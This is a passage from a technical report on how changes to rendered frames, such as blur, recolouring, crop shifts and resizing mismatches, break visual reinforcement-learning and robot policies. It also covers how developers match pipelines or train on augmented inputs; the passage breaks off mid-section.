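Blur raises a different problem because it can erase objects that a player needs to see. Korkmaz used a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. A 3 by 3 filter deletes any spot that covers fewer than five of the nine pixels. Pong's ball covers about two pixels of an 84 by 84 frame, so a filter applied at that size could erase it, and a person couldn't play without the ball either.

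Korkmaz calls the changes imperceptible based on the LPIPS similarity score but reports no test with people. Even by that score, blur altered the frames of Bank Heist and Time Pilot more than the searched attack did.

A policy can tolerate one slight change to the image and fail on another. When Korkmaz added between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel, an ordinary policy played almost as well as before, while a policy trained to resist attacks found by search failed almost completely. But blurring the image in Bank Heist reduced the ordinary policy's score by 98% and one attack-resistant policy's score by only 0.3%.

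### Published robot policies run a second time

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy built on a pretrained model of images and text. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the published scores of a VLA that won a 2025 contest on BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulator of household chores. The contest has 50 tasks, such as putting appliances in a cupboard and closing it. The policy attempts each task ten times from different starting positions, and its score is the average fraction of subgoals it achieves.

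Rasouli and colleagues used the released weights and the official random seeds and installation script, but their scores still differed from the published ones on most tasks, and by more than 27% on three of them. Their scores were not always lower; on one task they got 0.1, compared with a published score of 0.

They suspect the simulator, which does not produce exactly the same run each time. Lighting, shadows or the look of objects may vary slightly between runs, and they suggest that these small differences had a large effect on the policy. They inferred this cause without comparing the frames from the two runs or varying the lighting while holding everything else fixed.

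Chance could account for gaps of this size. If each attempt succeeds or fails with even odds, independently in the two runs, two averages over ten attempts will differ by 0.3 or more about a quarter of the time. Three such gaps among 50 tasks would therefore not be surprising. Because the weights and seeds were the same, something else must have made the runs diverge. The cause could have been the shadows, but it could equally have been tiny differences in the simulated physics or in another graphics card's arithmetic, enlarged by the feedback between actions and frames.

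A better test would be to save the simulator's states from one run, render each state on both machines, and check whether the policy chooses the same action for both images. If it always did, shadows could not be the cause.

The evidence that larger visual changes harm these models is firmer. Rasouli and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which performance fell substantially after experimenters added distracting objects, modified objects that were not part of the task, or changed the lighting, textures or camera position. The robots confused objects, collided with things or missed their grasp. Those experiments used fixed arms at a table, and some changes were not purely visual, because an added object can also get in the arm's way.

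### A camera crop moved by five pixels

In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an agent plays Breakout by watching a monitor through a camera. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The software crops the camera's picture to the game window, converts it to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels.

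The system has two versions. In the simpler one, only the camera is new, and the game still waits for the agent to choose each action. In the full version, the game runs on a second computer at 60 frames a second without waiting, and the agent presses keys through an emulated keyboard. Zhou and colleagues trained one agent in each version for 10 million steps, which took about 8 days with the camera alone and 19 days with the full system.

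They report a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A score of 0 matches random play, and a score of 1 matches an average human player. Each figure is the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half) of the results from 100 episodes.

Zhou and colleagues moved the crop up by five pixels and retested each trained agent without further training. The score fell from 0.65 to 0.02 with the camera alone and from 0.49 to 0.02 in the full system. With the usual Breakout baselines of 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for a person, that is a drop in the median score from 21 points to 2 with the camera alone and from 16 to 2 in the full system.

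The test isolates the effect of changing the picture well, because the same agent played the same game and only the crop changed. But it used only one agent per system, so we can't tell whether another training run would have produced an agent as fragile as these. The 100 episodes measure only how much a single agent's score varies.

Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether a person would notice the shift. The five pixels are in the camera's picture, before shrinking, and the paper doesn't give the size of the crop. If the crop were 420 pixels high, the shift would be exactly one pixel in the agent's frame. A person would probably miss a shift of that size without a flicker test, and it seems very unlikely to stop anyone from playing.

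The collapse probably happened because the camera never moved during training. The paddle in Breakout travels only sideways, so it occupied the same rows of pixels in every training frame, and moving the crop put it in different rows. Like the Impala network, the standard network for this training method has separate weights for each position, which makes it easy for a policy to depend on exact height. The camera introduced blur, reflections and flicker throughout training, but these did not teach the agents to tolerate a shift.

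### From the emulator's frames to a camera's

Zhou and colleagues also trained an agent on frames taken directly from the game software. It scored 11.6, or a median of 336 points, far better than the other two agents. Its score fell to 0.006 when it played through the camera with the game still waiting for its actions, and it scored 0.02 in the full system.

The camera's frames were darker and slightly blurred, with some distortion and different colours. Zhou and colleagues consider these differences minor for a person, who could still play. A person could easily tell the two frames apart side by side, so the change is more visible than the five-pixel shift, though both left the agents at about the level of random play.

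Researchers working on robot arms found much the same thing a decade earlier. *Adversarial Discriminative Sim-to-real Transfer of Visuo-motor Policies* (Zhang, Leitner and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2015 experiment with a policy trained in a crude simulator. Even inside the simulator, the policy's performance fell dramatically when the image was shifted slightly, random noise was added or the colour values were rescaled. In 2016, performance was worse still when the input came from a real camera pointed at the simulator's screen. By 2017, the group could transfer such policies to a real arm for a simple reaching task after further training on a small number of real images. The paper gives no scores for the 2015 and 2016 failures, so it is unclear how severe they were.

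### Recoloured Atari games

Delfosse and colleagues made more than 200 variants of Atari games by changing values in the console's memory while a game runs. Some variants change only colours. The team tested agents trained on the original games, with 30 episodes for each variant, and reported interquartile means. The table shows the points scored in Breakout by six agents, each named after its training method.

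| Agent | Original colours | All bricks red | Paddle and ball red |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 123 | 144 | 4 |
| C51 | 41 | 23 | 2 |
| PPO | 391 | 413 | 4 |
| IMPALA | 303 | 247 | 76 |
| i-DQN | 259 | 103 | 8 |
| M-DQN | 284 | 261 | 15 |

The bricks cover thousands of pixels at the start of a game, while the paddle and ball together cover fewer than a hundred. Yet recolouring the bricks clearly harmed only one agent, i-DQN, while recolouring the paddle and ball ruined the performance of nearly all of them. The damage depended less on how many pixels changed than on whether they belonged to something the agent had to follow.

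In Boxing, coloring the player red lowered the scores of all six agents from between 77 and 99 points to between −7 and −1. Coloring the cars black in Freeway had a smaller effect, with PPO falling from 31 points to 25 and DQN from 27 to 10.

In River Raid, where the player flies a jet along a river, five agents that had scored between 11,000 and 17,500 points scored only 234 to 721 after a colour change. Random play on the recoloured game earns about 1,480, and an agent that simply couldn't make out the river should do about as well. The much lower scores suggest that the new colours repeatedly triggered a harmful action, or left the agents stuck on one.

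Delfosse and colleagues also tested people, which the other studies did not. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variant for 15. The average human score rose from 8 to 10 in Breakout with the red paddle and ball, and from −3 to −1 in Boxing. Everyone played the variant last, so practice may have raised their scores, but the results leave little doubt that people could still play the recoloured games.

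Some of the agents received a map of the objects' locations instead of the ordinary picture. One of these agents scored 259 in the original Breakout and 256 with the red paddle and ball. Once the objects had been located, then, choosing good actions was no harder in the recoloured game.

In Space Invaders, Delfosse and colleagues moved the player's protective shields to the right by one or three pixels, a change they say people often fail to notice. DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 with the one-pixel move and to 475 with the three-pixel move, while PPO's barely changed with one pixel and fell from 1,406 to 1,158 with three. The move changes the state of the game as well as the picture, as the filled-in line in Amidar does, because the shields block different shots in their new position.

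### One visual factor at a time

Cherepanov and colleagues designed KAGE-Bench to separate visual factors that other tests mix together. Its game is a side-scrolling platformer in which the agent runs and jumps to the right. The agent succeeds if it covers a set distance before time runs out. It earns reward for covering new ground and receives small penalties for jumping, standing still and taking time. At each step it sees one colour frame of 128 by 128 pixels, the same size as VPT's.

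The benchmark has 34 pairs of settings. In each pair, the agent trains on one setting and is tested on the other, which differs in a single visual parameter, while the game's rules, physics and rewards stay the same. Cherepanov and colleagues trained a convolutional network with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, ten times for each pair. The table gives the average success rates for the six groups of pairs.

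| What changed | Pairs | Success, training setting | Success, test setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and image filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Colour of the level | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Other characters and shapes | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| The agent's own appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

These figures are best-case results. For every run, Cherepanov and colleagues kept the highest success rate reached at any time during training, separately for each setting, because they wanted to know how much of the gap a method could close in principle. A developer who picked the version of the network that did best on the training setting might see a larger loss.

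The group averages hide large differences between pairs. Below, the losses are percentages of the agent's success rate and distance in its training setting.

| Trained with | Tested with | Success lost | Distance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal colours | Hues rotated by 180 degrees | 98.8% | 23.5% |
| Normal colours | Colour saturation set to zero | 98.0% | 12.6% |
| Normal colours | Random colour changes | 91.3% | −3.4% |
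| Normal picture | Strong random noise | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Normal picture | Pixelation by a factor of 3 | 34.3% | 6.6% |
| No extra lights | Four lights | 95.5% | 25.8% |
| Black background | Purple background | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| One background picture | Another background picture | 9.6% | 1.4% |
| No other shapes | Seven copies of the agent's shape | 92.0% | 12.8% |
| No other characters | 27 kinds of character | 0.0% | 0.1% |
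| Agent as a teal circle | Agent as a pink circle | 14.1% | 2.1% |

With random colour changes, the agent's best distance was slightly greater than in training, but it almost never finished. Running to the right takes little vision, so a policy can keep doing it when the picture is unfamiliar. Finishing in time probably depends on judging a few jumps correctly, and one bad jump can waste the time the agent needed. A developer who looked only at distance would conclude that the colour changes were harmless.

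Unlike the other changes, some background changes also impaired the agent's movement. An agent trained on plain black travelled less than half as far when the background was purple. In a further test, Cherepanov and colleagues added colours to the background one at a time, and success fell with each addition. But an agent trained with a detailed picture behind the game lost little when another picture replaced it. A purple background is simpler than a photograph, so visual complexity can't explain the failure. An agent trained only on black backgrounds has had no reason to learn to ignore the background.

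Other characters hurt performance mainly when they could be mistaken for the agent. Adding 27 kinds of moving character did not hurt the performance of an agent drawn as a skeleton, but an agent drawn as a teal circle almost never finished when seven copies of its own shape were added.

### What the comparison shows

The studies differ in how well they separate the picture from everything else, and in what they establish about human players.

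| Test | Did only the frame change? | Evidence about people |
|---|---|---|
| Korkmaz, Atari | Yes | Similarity scores only |
| Zhou and colleagues, moved crop | Yes | None |
| Zhou and colleagues, emulator to camera | Yes in the simpler system; the full one adds delays | The researchers' own judgement |
| Rasouli and colleagues, second run | Unknown | None |
| Delfosse and colleagues, recolouring | Yes | People played some of the variants |
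| Cherepanov and colleagues, KAGE-Bench | Yes | None, but the changes are obvious |

No study in the table showed that people couldn't see the change that broke the agent. Korkmaz's one-pixel shift and the moved crop are the most likely to go unnoticed, but people would probably see both in a flicker test. The lighting differences that Rasouli and colleagues suspect may be invisible, but nobody has shown that they caused any failures. For most practical purposes, it matters more whether a person can still do the task, and the experiments with recoloured games show directly that people can.

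PPO played Breakout with red bricks as well as before, but i-DQN lost more than half its score with the same change. These results rule out two simple explanations, that any unfamiliar pixel is enough to break a policy and that some changes are harmful in themselves. Whether a change does damage depends on what a particular policy relies on, so a developer can't conclude that a new renderer is safe for one agent because another agent coped with it.

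The studies don't show how often an ordinary change of renderer causes a failure, because the researchers selected many of their tests with failure in mind. The average results depend on that selection as much as on the agents. Korkmaz apparently tuned the strength of each change to the game. Cherepanov and colleagues used a trial run to choose 34 pairs that included both severe and mild losses. For the comparison with people, Delfosse and colleagues picked variants on which most agents did badly.

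None of these experiments replaced one resizing routine with another, the change that MineStudio's developers warn about in Minecraft. Pixelation in KAGE-Bench comes closest, since it also removes fine detail and leaves the colours and layout mostly intact. It was the mildest of the nine filters, but it still reduced the agent's successes by a third.

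## Matching the training and test pipelines

A developer can remove an observation shift by making the test pipeline process frames exactly as the training pipeline did. Most of the work is finding where the pipelines differ, because the software reports no fault. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* uses the term "silent errors" for cases where the evaluation finishes but some predictions are wrong.

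### Comparing the frames

The procedure starts from saved states, so that both pipelines draw the same scene.

1. Save a set of reference states, along with the training pipeline's output after each stage (drawing, compression, resizing and scaling). For the Minecraft agent, a useful set would include a distant tree, an open inventory and a dark cave. The files should hold plain arrays. Wang and colleagues stored their processed images this way instead of as JPEGs, which would have compressed them again.

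2. Load the same states in the test pipeline and save its output after each stage.

3. Subtract the two arrays at each stage, and record the largest difference and the number of pixels that differ. The average difference is a poor guide. If a vertical line has the value 255 in one 128 by 128 frame and 51 in the other, the average difference over the frame is only 1.6 levels.

4. Find the first stage where the outputs differ, fix it and repeat the comparison. Later stages inherit the first difference, which can hide a second fault. To test a later stage alone, feed it the training pipeline's saved output from the stage before.

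It helps to first run the training pipeline twice on each state. If the two outputs differ, perhaps because of an animation, smaller differences between the training and test pipelines are weak evidence of a mismatch.

The pattern of the differences often points to the cause.

| What differs | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Every value, by a factor of 255 | One pipeline scales colours from 0 to 1 |
| Coloured areas but not grey ones | Swapped red and blue |
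| Every edge, with flat areas unchanged | A small shift or a different crop |
| Mainly thin lines and speckle | A different resizing kernel |
| Blocks of 8 by 8 pixels | JPEG compression |
| Mid-tones, with black and white unchanged | A different gamma curve |

If the training and test pipelines give the policy identical input arrays, the images can be ruled out as the cause of a failure, but only for the states compared. If the policy still acts differently on identical arrays, the cause is in a later step. *SysNoise* separates preprocessing differences from differences in the network's arithmetic and in the processing of its output.

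A developer can't always start the comparison at the first stage. VPT learned from online videos that came without saved game states, so a developer can compare only the steps after the recorded frame.

### Comparing the actions

If the arrays differ, the developer can run the policy on each pair of frames and compare its action probabilities. One measure is the total variation distance:

TV(s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a|f(s)) − π(a|f′(s))|

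In the tree example, the chance of attacking falls from 0.99 to 0.90 and the chance of doing something else rises from 0.01 to 0.10, so the distance is 0.09. The average of this distance over the states the agent visits with its old frames is the ε in the T²ε bound on lost reward.

Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(s) = Σₐ π(a|f(s)) · log[π(a|f(s)) / π(a|f′(s))]

It is about 0.07 for the tree, using natural logarithms. It grows without limit as the new probability of an action approaches zero, so it is useful for detecting when the policy has almost stopped taking an action it used to take occasionally, such as opening a menu.

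Some robot policies produce movements by gradually refining random noise and don't give a probability for each action. For these, the developer can use the same noise with both frames and compare the movements directly. For a policy with memory, the developer has to compare whole sequences of paired frames, with both sequences starting from the same memory.

Like any offline test, this one shows which frames change the policy's behaviour but not how much the change harms performance. A small divergence beside lava can do more harm than a large one that only sends the agent round the other side of a tree.

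### Swapping one stage at a time in live runs

Only live runs measure how much return the policy loses. The developer starts with the faulty test pipeline, replaces one stage with the training version and runs a batch of episodes. The developer then does the reverse, putting one test stage into the training pipeline. Testing in both directions is useful because two faults can each be enough to ruin an episode, and repairing only one of them then changes nothing.

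In *PolaRiS* (2025), Jain, Zhang and colleagues ran a coarser version of this with a real robot arm. When the policy received simulated pictures while the real arm carried out its actions, performance fell by about 25% across three tasks. When it received real pictures while the arm followed simulated movements, performance didn't fall. The pictures therefore caused most of the drop in performance in their simulator, although the differences were as minor as a slight change in lighting or missing shadows between objects.

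Detecting a fall in success from 80% to 70% in a live comparison takes about 300 episodes with each pipeline. Starting both pipelines from the same states reduces the noise, but using the same seed and episode number doesn't guarantee the same starting state. Islam (2026), in *Verifying Test-State Identity in Paired Evaluation of Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran four copies of a robot simulator side by side and made two of them end their episodes early. The next four episodes should have used starting states 4, 5, 6 and 7, but they used 20, 5, 22 and 7. Islam used scripted controllers instead of trained policies, but a worse rendering pipeline could cause the same problem by changing when episodes end.

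Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, which covers the software Islam tested, recommends using the same seed, fixing the starting states, and running all of a task's episodes in one batch. Islam also recommends logging the starting state that the simulator actually used.

### How OpenVLA and π0 reproduce their training frames

OpenVLA is an open-source vision-language-action model. Researchers often test it on LIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks. *libero_utils.py*, a copy of part of its evaluation code, processes each simulated picture as follows:

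- It rotates the picture by 180 degrees, because the training frames had the same rotation.

- It compresses the picture as a JPEG and immediately decompresses it. The simulator has no need for a JPEG, but the software that built the training data stored frames that way.

- It resizes the picture with TensorFlow's Lanczos filter, with antialiasing on, and rounds the result to whole numbers from 0 to 255. A comment explains that this follows the data loader used in OpenVLA's training.

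Another file, *openvla_utils.py*, handles policies trained on randomly altered images. It crops each picture to the central 90% of its area and enlarges the crop to 224 by 224 pixels. Each side of the crop is √0.9, or about 95%, of the original length. According to a comment in the code, the sides should not be multiplied by 0.9, which would leave only 81% of the area. Both files load TensorFlow just to process images, even though the policy runs in PyTorch.

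Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *vla-eval* that leaving out the crop, which OpenVLA's paper doesn't mention, lowered the success rate by about 3 percentage points. With the crop, they reached 76.2% on LIBERO, within 0.3 points of the published score. If they measured the drop over their usual 2,000 episodes, it is about twice the standard error, so it is probably real but could be noticeably larger or smaller than 3 points.

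Other mismatches reduce success far more. Giving the X-VLA policy the wrong source for the robot's own position lowered its success on LIBERO from 97.8% to 42%. Confusing absolute positions with relative movements resulted in 0% success. Choi and colleagues found each of these faults only by comparing intermediate values with those from the original code. Because the images may not be the main problem, developers should compare everything that enters and leaves the policy.

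The robotics company Physical Intelligence built π0, another vision-language-action model. The model's code includes a function meant to replicate TensorFlow's resize-with-padding, which keeps the image's proportions and fills the remaining space with black. To fit a 640 by 360 frame into 224 by 224 pixels, the function divides both sides by the larger of 640/224 and 360/224, which gives 224 by 126. It then adds 49 black rows above and 49 below. It pads with 0 when pixel values run from 0 to 255, but with −1 when they run from −1 to 1, because 0 would then produce grey bars.

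The code has one version of this function for JAX, a numerical computing library, and one for PyTorch. Both use linear interpolation and produce the same layout. But JAX's resize antialiases by default, while the PyTorch call leaves antialiasing off, as TensorFlow does by default, so the two versions can give different pixels when the picture shrinks. The difference should be small in π0's LIBERO test, where the picture shrinks only from 256 to 224 pixels. A 640 by 360 frame shrinks by a factor of nearly 3, so thin lines could look quite different. There appears to be no published measurement of how much this hurts π0's performance.

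### Preventing a mismatch

The simplest protection is to have the training and test programs call the same preprocessing function. Developers often avoid this because the training version is slow or depends on a large library. The default mode of PyTorch's *OpenVLAImagePreprocessor* follows the original order of steps and interpolation without TensorFlow, while a faster mode uses bicubic resizing. The central crop is off by default, so forgetting to turn it on could reproduce the loss that Choi and colleagues measured.

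The same function shows why the number format has to be explicit. If a picture's values are decimals and none is above 1, the function treats them as being on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplies them by 255. An almost black frame that was already on a scale from 0 to 255 could then become black and white.

Fixed library versions keep a shared function from changing when somebody updates the software. Choi and colleagues package each test environment in a container, a bundle of software with set versions, and save the configuration with every result. A container normally uses the host computer's graphics driver, so the developer needs to record the driver version separately. Hardware can also add a conversion step to the deployed system, because some decoding chips listed in *SysNoise* use a different colour format.

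Storing the preprocessing settings in the same folder as the network's weights makes it harder to run a policy with the wrong settings. Choi and colleagues load OpenVLA's image processor from such a folder. But the stored processor must include every preprocessing step. In *openvla_utils.py*, the central crop happens before the processor receives the picture, so loading the correct processor doesn't restore a missing crop.

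Automated tests can rerun the saved reference frames whenever the code changes. On the same computer, resizing should usually reproduce the stored arrays exactly. Rendering on another graphics card may need a tolerance of one or two intensity levels per pixel, with a separate limit on how many pixels may differ by more.

These tests detect changes, but they don't establish that the original pipeline was correct. *VPT actions data loading bug* describes a test that used camera movements with known values. The correct output was 5.625 degrees, but VPT's data loader returned 5 because it stored the value in an integer array. Comparing a new loader with the old one would have missed this, since both would have returned 5. The bug affected actions, but a pixel pipeline can have the same kind of fault. A policy trained on faulty frames needs the same fault at test time, unless the developer fixes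 the pipeline and retrains the policy.

### Making a simulator resemble the real camera

Matching is harder when a policy learned from a real camera and the test takes place in a simulator, because no shared function can produce both pictures. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, tried to make the simulator similar enough to predict which policies do best on real robots. Their system, SIMPLER, places a real photograph behind the simulated robot and objects:

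I′ = M · I_sim + (1 − M) · I_real

M is 1 for pixels that show the robot or a movable object and 0 elsewhere. They also copied real textures onto the simulated objects and adjusted the robot's colours. Separately, they tuned the simulated motors to follow recorded movements.

To judge the simulator, they found, for each policy, the largest real difference in success between it and any policy the simulator misranked against it, then averaged these differences, so lower scores are better. For six policies on three groups of tasks, matching scored 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. Averaging results over many randomly altered scenes scored 0.143, and ranking policies by their prediction error on recorded data scored 0.375. About four-fifths of matching's advantage over random alteration came from opening and closing drawers, and the rest came from picking up a can. The two methods tied on moving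 one object near another.

Li and colleagues also matched only parts of the drawer scene and tested three policies. The last column gives the average difference between simulated and real success rates.

| Real background | Drawer texture | Robot texture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 27 points |
| No | Yes | Yes | 33 points |
| Yes | No | No | 20 points |
| Yes | Yes | No | 25 points |
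| Yes | Yes | Yes | 14 points |

Some partial matches gave worse results than matching less. Li and colleagues suggest that a scene that mixes realistic and unrealistic parts can itself confuse a policy. Repairing only one stage of a pipeline may have the same effect, so a single unsuccessful repair doesn't prove that the stage was harmless.

Many newer robot policies use a camera on the robot's wrist, and a fixed background photograph can't follow a moving camera. For their PolaRiS method, Jain and colleagues instead reconstructed whole scenes from short videos with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured patches that software can draw from any angle. Policy rankings in these scenes were still unreliable until the team trained each policy for 1,000 more steps on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The correlation between simulated and real performance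 then averaged 0.9, although none of the simulated training scenes appeared in the test. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports that PolaRiS results correlated poorly with real results in a new scene when policies didn't get this extra training.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared simulated and real results for five newer policies using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. SIMPLER averaged 0.40, and REALM, a more recent simulator, averaged 0.70. SIMPLER did badly when the experimenters changed the layout or the wording of instructions. When only the visuals changed, SIMPLER scored 0.70 and REALM 0.60, so SIMPLER's low average isn't good evidence against visual matching. Brief extra training in REALM raised REALM's average to 0.875.

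Realistic rendering doesn't guarantee that a simulator will rank policies correctly. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa et al., 2026) reconstructed three scenes and compared two policies on three tasks in each. The same policy won in simulation and on the real robot in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the real policies succeeded 8 and 7 times out of 20, a difference that could easily be chance. The team then damaged the reconstructions and tried to predict from image-quality scores when the simulator would rank the wrong policy first. Predictions from the best score, SSIM, were correct in 32 of 45 cases, fewer than the 35 they would have gotten by always assuming the simulator's ranking was correct.

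### Does matching hide brittleness?

One objection to pipeline matching is that it doesn't make the policy more robust. Restoring bilinear resizing doesn't change the weights, so a policy that fails on area-averaged frames will still fail on them. A high score on matched frames could therefore give developers false confidence that the policy will work when the robot gets a slightly different camera.

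A known mismatch in an evaluation is worth fixing even if the failure it causes shows that the policy is brittle. If the wrong resizing routine exists only in the test program, the low score results from a fault that the deployed system won't have. The fault could also reverse a comparison between two policies if one tolerates it better. Removing it gives the developer a baseline for measuring brittleness by changing the frames on purpose.

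SIMPLER shows that a matched simulator can reveal brittleness. Octo-Base, one of the policies that Li and colleagues tested, picked up a can in 0% of attempts with the simulator's original robot-arm texture and in 29.3% with one of the adjusted textures. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the change. When Li and colleagues wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again more sensitive than RT-1-X. The simulator also predicted how the policies would react to new tables. Patterned surfaces lowered success by 24 points in simulation and 25 on the real robot, while plain colours lowered it by 2 and 4.

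The objection is stronger when developers match the policy to the simulator by training it further, because they are then no longer testing the original policy. *A Practical Recipe* warns that too much of this training can make a policy fit fixed movements and obscure how well it generalises. Jain and colleagues also found that training for too long weakened the correlation with real results.

Matching also requires knowing both pipelines. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) describes a way to handle a moved camera without retraining the policy. A second network uses the new camera's pictures to generate the view the training camera would have had, then passes it to the policy. The network needs the camera parameters, which describe the lens and position, so the method doesn't work with an unknown camera. No method can recover the true appearance of something the new camera can't see.

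Even with a known camera, a developer may be able to match only the image format. In the Breakout experiment, Zhou and colleagues matched the simulator's format by cropping, but the camera's blur and reflections remained. VPT's online videos have no single training pipeline to copy, because players recorded them with many different settings. A developer can match the final shrink to 128 by 128 pixels, but not all the earlier changes to the images.

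## Training on varied inputs

When developers can't match a pipeline because they don't know it in advance, such as that of a camera fitted to a robot later, they can vary the frames during training so that relying on the details of any one pipeline no longer helps the policy.

### The averaged objective

Ordinary training maximises J(π, f), the expected return with frames from one pipeline f. Training on varied inputs maximises the average over a distribution P of pipelines:

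J̄(π) = E[ J(π, f) ], where f is a random draw from P

The training program picks a pipeline at random for each episode and otherwise trains as usual. Mahajan and Zhang, for example, draw a new camera angle at the start of every episode.

The earlier example of turning towards a tree shows why this helps. The policy combines the trunk's position, with weight α, and an aliasing pattern in the leaves, with weight 1 − α. With the original pipeline, every value of α produces the correct turn s. Now suppose half the training frames come from a second pipeline that removes the pattern. On those frames the policy turns by only αs, so its average squared error over all frames is

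½ · (1 − α)² · s²

which is zero only when α = 1. Relying on the artefact used to cost nothing in training, and now it raises the error.

Averaging over pipelines gives rare ones little weight. If the second pipeline supplies only 1% of the frames, the penalty for relying on the pattern is a fiftieth of what it would be with an even split, so training corrects that reliance more slowly. Pipelines outside P get no weight. A large network might also learn to recognise each pipeline and apply a separate rule to it, which is easy with two pipelines and presumably much harder with thousands.

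Averaging can also lower the score on the original pipeline. When leaves hide the trunk, the aliasing pattern may be the best clue to where the tree is, and a policy that has learned to ignore the pattern can't use it.

### Altering the frame or the simulator

Data augmentation keeps the original pipeline and applies a random change g to each finished frame, so the policy receives g(f(s)). The change may be geometric, such as a shift or rotation, or photometric, such as a different colour balance (*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Domain randomization instead changes the simulator's settings before rendering.

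Augmentation works on recordings, so it is the natural choice for a policy like VPT that learned from video. It can't add details missing from the original frame, such as the far side of an object or a thin line lost when the frame was shrunk. Domain randomization can add them because the simulator renders the scene again, but it needs a simulator with adjustable lights, surfaces and cameras.

Many projects vary both the simulated scene and the finished images. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robot policies trained with 920 lighting conditions, 957 surface textures and camera positions that vary slightly around the real one. The training program then changes the colours of the finished frames, blurs them or turns them grey. The team chose wide, plausible ranges without tuning them much.

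### Random shifts

Most of the basic augmentation methods for reinforcement learning date from 2020 and 2021. RAD, one of the earliest, alters the frames and then runs an ordinary learning algorithm on them. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) credits RAD with the first broad use of augmentation in the field.

The most popular alteration is a random shift. *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) adds 4 pixels to each side of an 84 by 84 frame by repeating the border pixels, then cuts out an 84 by 84 window at a random position. This moves the picture by up to 4 pixels in each direction, which gives 81 possible positions.

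DrQ, the method of *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), averages over several shifted copies. It builds on Q-learning, with Q(o, a) for the network's estimate of the return of action a. The network's target y is the reward r plus its own discounted estimate for the next frame o′. Written for plain Q-learning, DrQ uses

y = r + γ · (1/K) · Σₖ maxₐ′ Q(gₖ(o′), a′)

loss = (1/M) · Σₘ [Q(gₘ(o), a) − y]²

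where each gₖ and gₘ is a separate random shift. Averaging over K copies steadies the target, and averaging over M copies pushes the predictions for different shifts of one frame towards the same number. With K = M = 1, DrQ is essentially RAD.

Random shifts raised scores a good deal, but apparently not by teaching policies to tolerate shifts. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) points out that the camera in the usual test tasks stays fixed relative to the agent, so tolerating shifts has no obvious use. In one of these tasks, making a simulated cheetah run, an agent trained without shifts made no consistent progress. An agent trained with shifts for only the first 500,000 steps did slightly better than one that used them throughout. The shifts mainly prevented instability early in training, so a higher score from this method is poor evidence that a policy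 will work with a new renderer.

### Keeping the actions equal across altered copies

PPO, which was used to train many of the agents in this report, needs more care. It collects a batch of episodes, then updates the policy several times on that batch. To account for changes in the policy since the batch was collected, PPO multiplies each action's advantage by the ratio π_new(a|o) / π_old(a|o). This ratio should be exactly 1 before the first update.

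Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, show that altering the stored frames makes PPO's ratio wrong, because the numerator becomes π_new(a|g(o)) while the denominator still uses the original frame. If an alteration had the same effect as the new renderer in the tree example, the chance of not attacking would rise from 0.01 to 0.10, and the ratio for not attacking would be 10 even though the policy hadn't changed. In some of their experiments, PPO trained on altered frames failed to learn a good policy.

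Their method, DrAC, leaves the PPO calculation alone and adds a penalty:

1. Play with unaltered frames and store them.

2. For each stored frame o, compute the action probabilities π(a|o) and the value V(o), which is the return the network expects from there. Treat both as fixed targets.

3. Alter the frame and compute π(a|g(o)) and V(g(o)).

4. Update the network to maximise

J_PPO − λ · ( KL[π(·|o) ‖ π(·|g(o))] + [V(o) − V(g(o))]² )

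During training, the KL term measures disagreement between the copies, using the same divergence that a developer can use to compare two pipelines. The weight λ sets how much this disagreement counts relative to reward.

On unseen levels of the 16 Procgen games, DrAC averaged 138% of ordinary PPO's return, and the same alterations without the penalty averaged 131%. Both figures use the best of eight alterations for each game. When the program picked an alteration at random before each update, DrAC averaged only 103%, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right alteration for the game. Unseen levels also have new layouts, so these figures don't measure tolerance to changed rendering alone.

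A simulator can draw the same state in two ways, which allows a more direct version of this training. Mahajan and Zhang trained a network to give both drawings the same internal summary, and to place different states further apart the more their rewards and later consequences differ. After training with camera angles of up to about 34 degrees to either side, their walking agent did better at 45 degrees than two agents trained with older methods. Scores fell slightly when they removed only the loss term that compares two drawings of one state, and much more when they removed every term that compares different camera angles. However, their network also received the camera angle as an input, which a developer working with an unknown pipeline couldn't supply.

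### Stabilising value learning

In Q-learning, augmentation can cause training to diverge. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) traces this to the target y, the value the network is trained to predict. Augmenting the next frame changes the target for the same experience from one update to the next. The network has to fit these changing targets, and its errors enter the next round of targets. Strong augmentation can also dominate training so much that the network never learns good estimates, even for unaugmented frames.

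Their method, SVEA, computes the target only from the unaltered next frame and trains on both copies of the current one:

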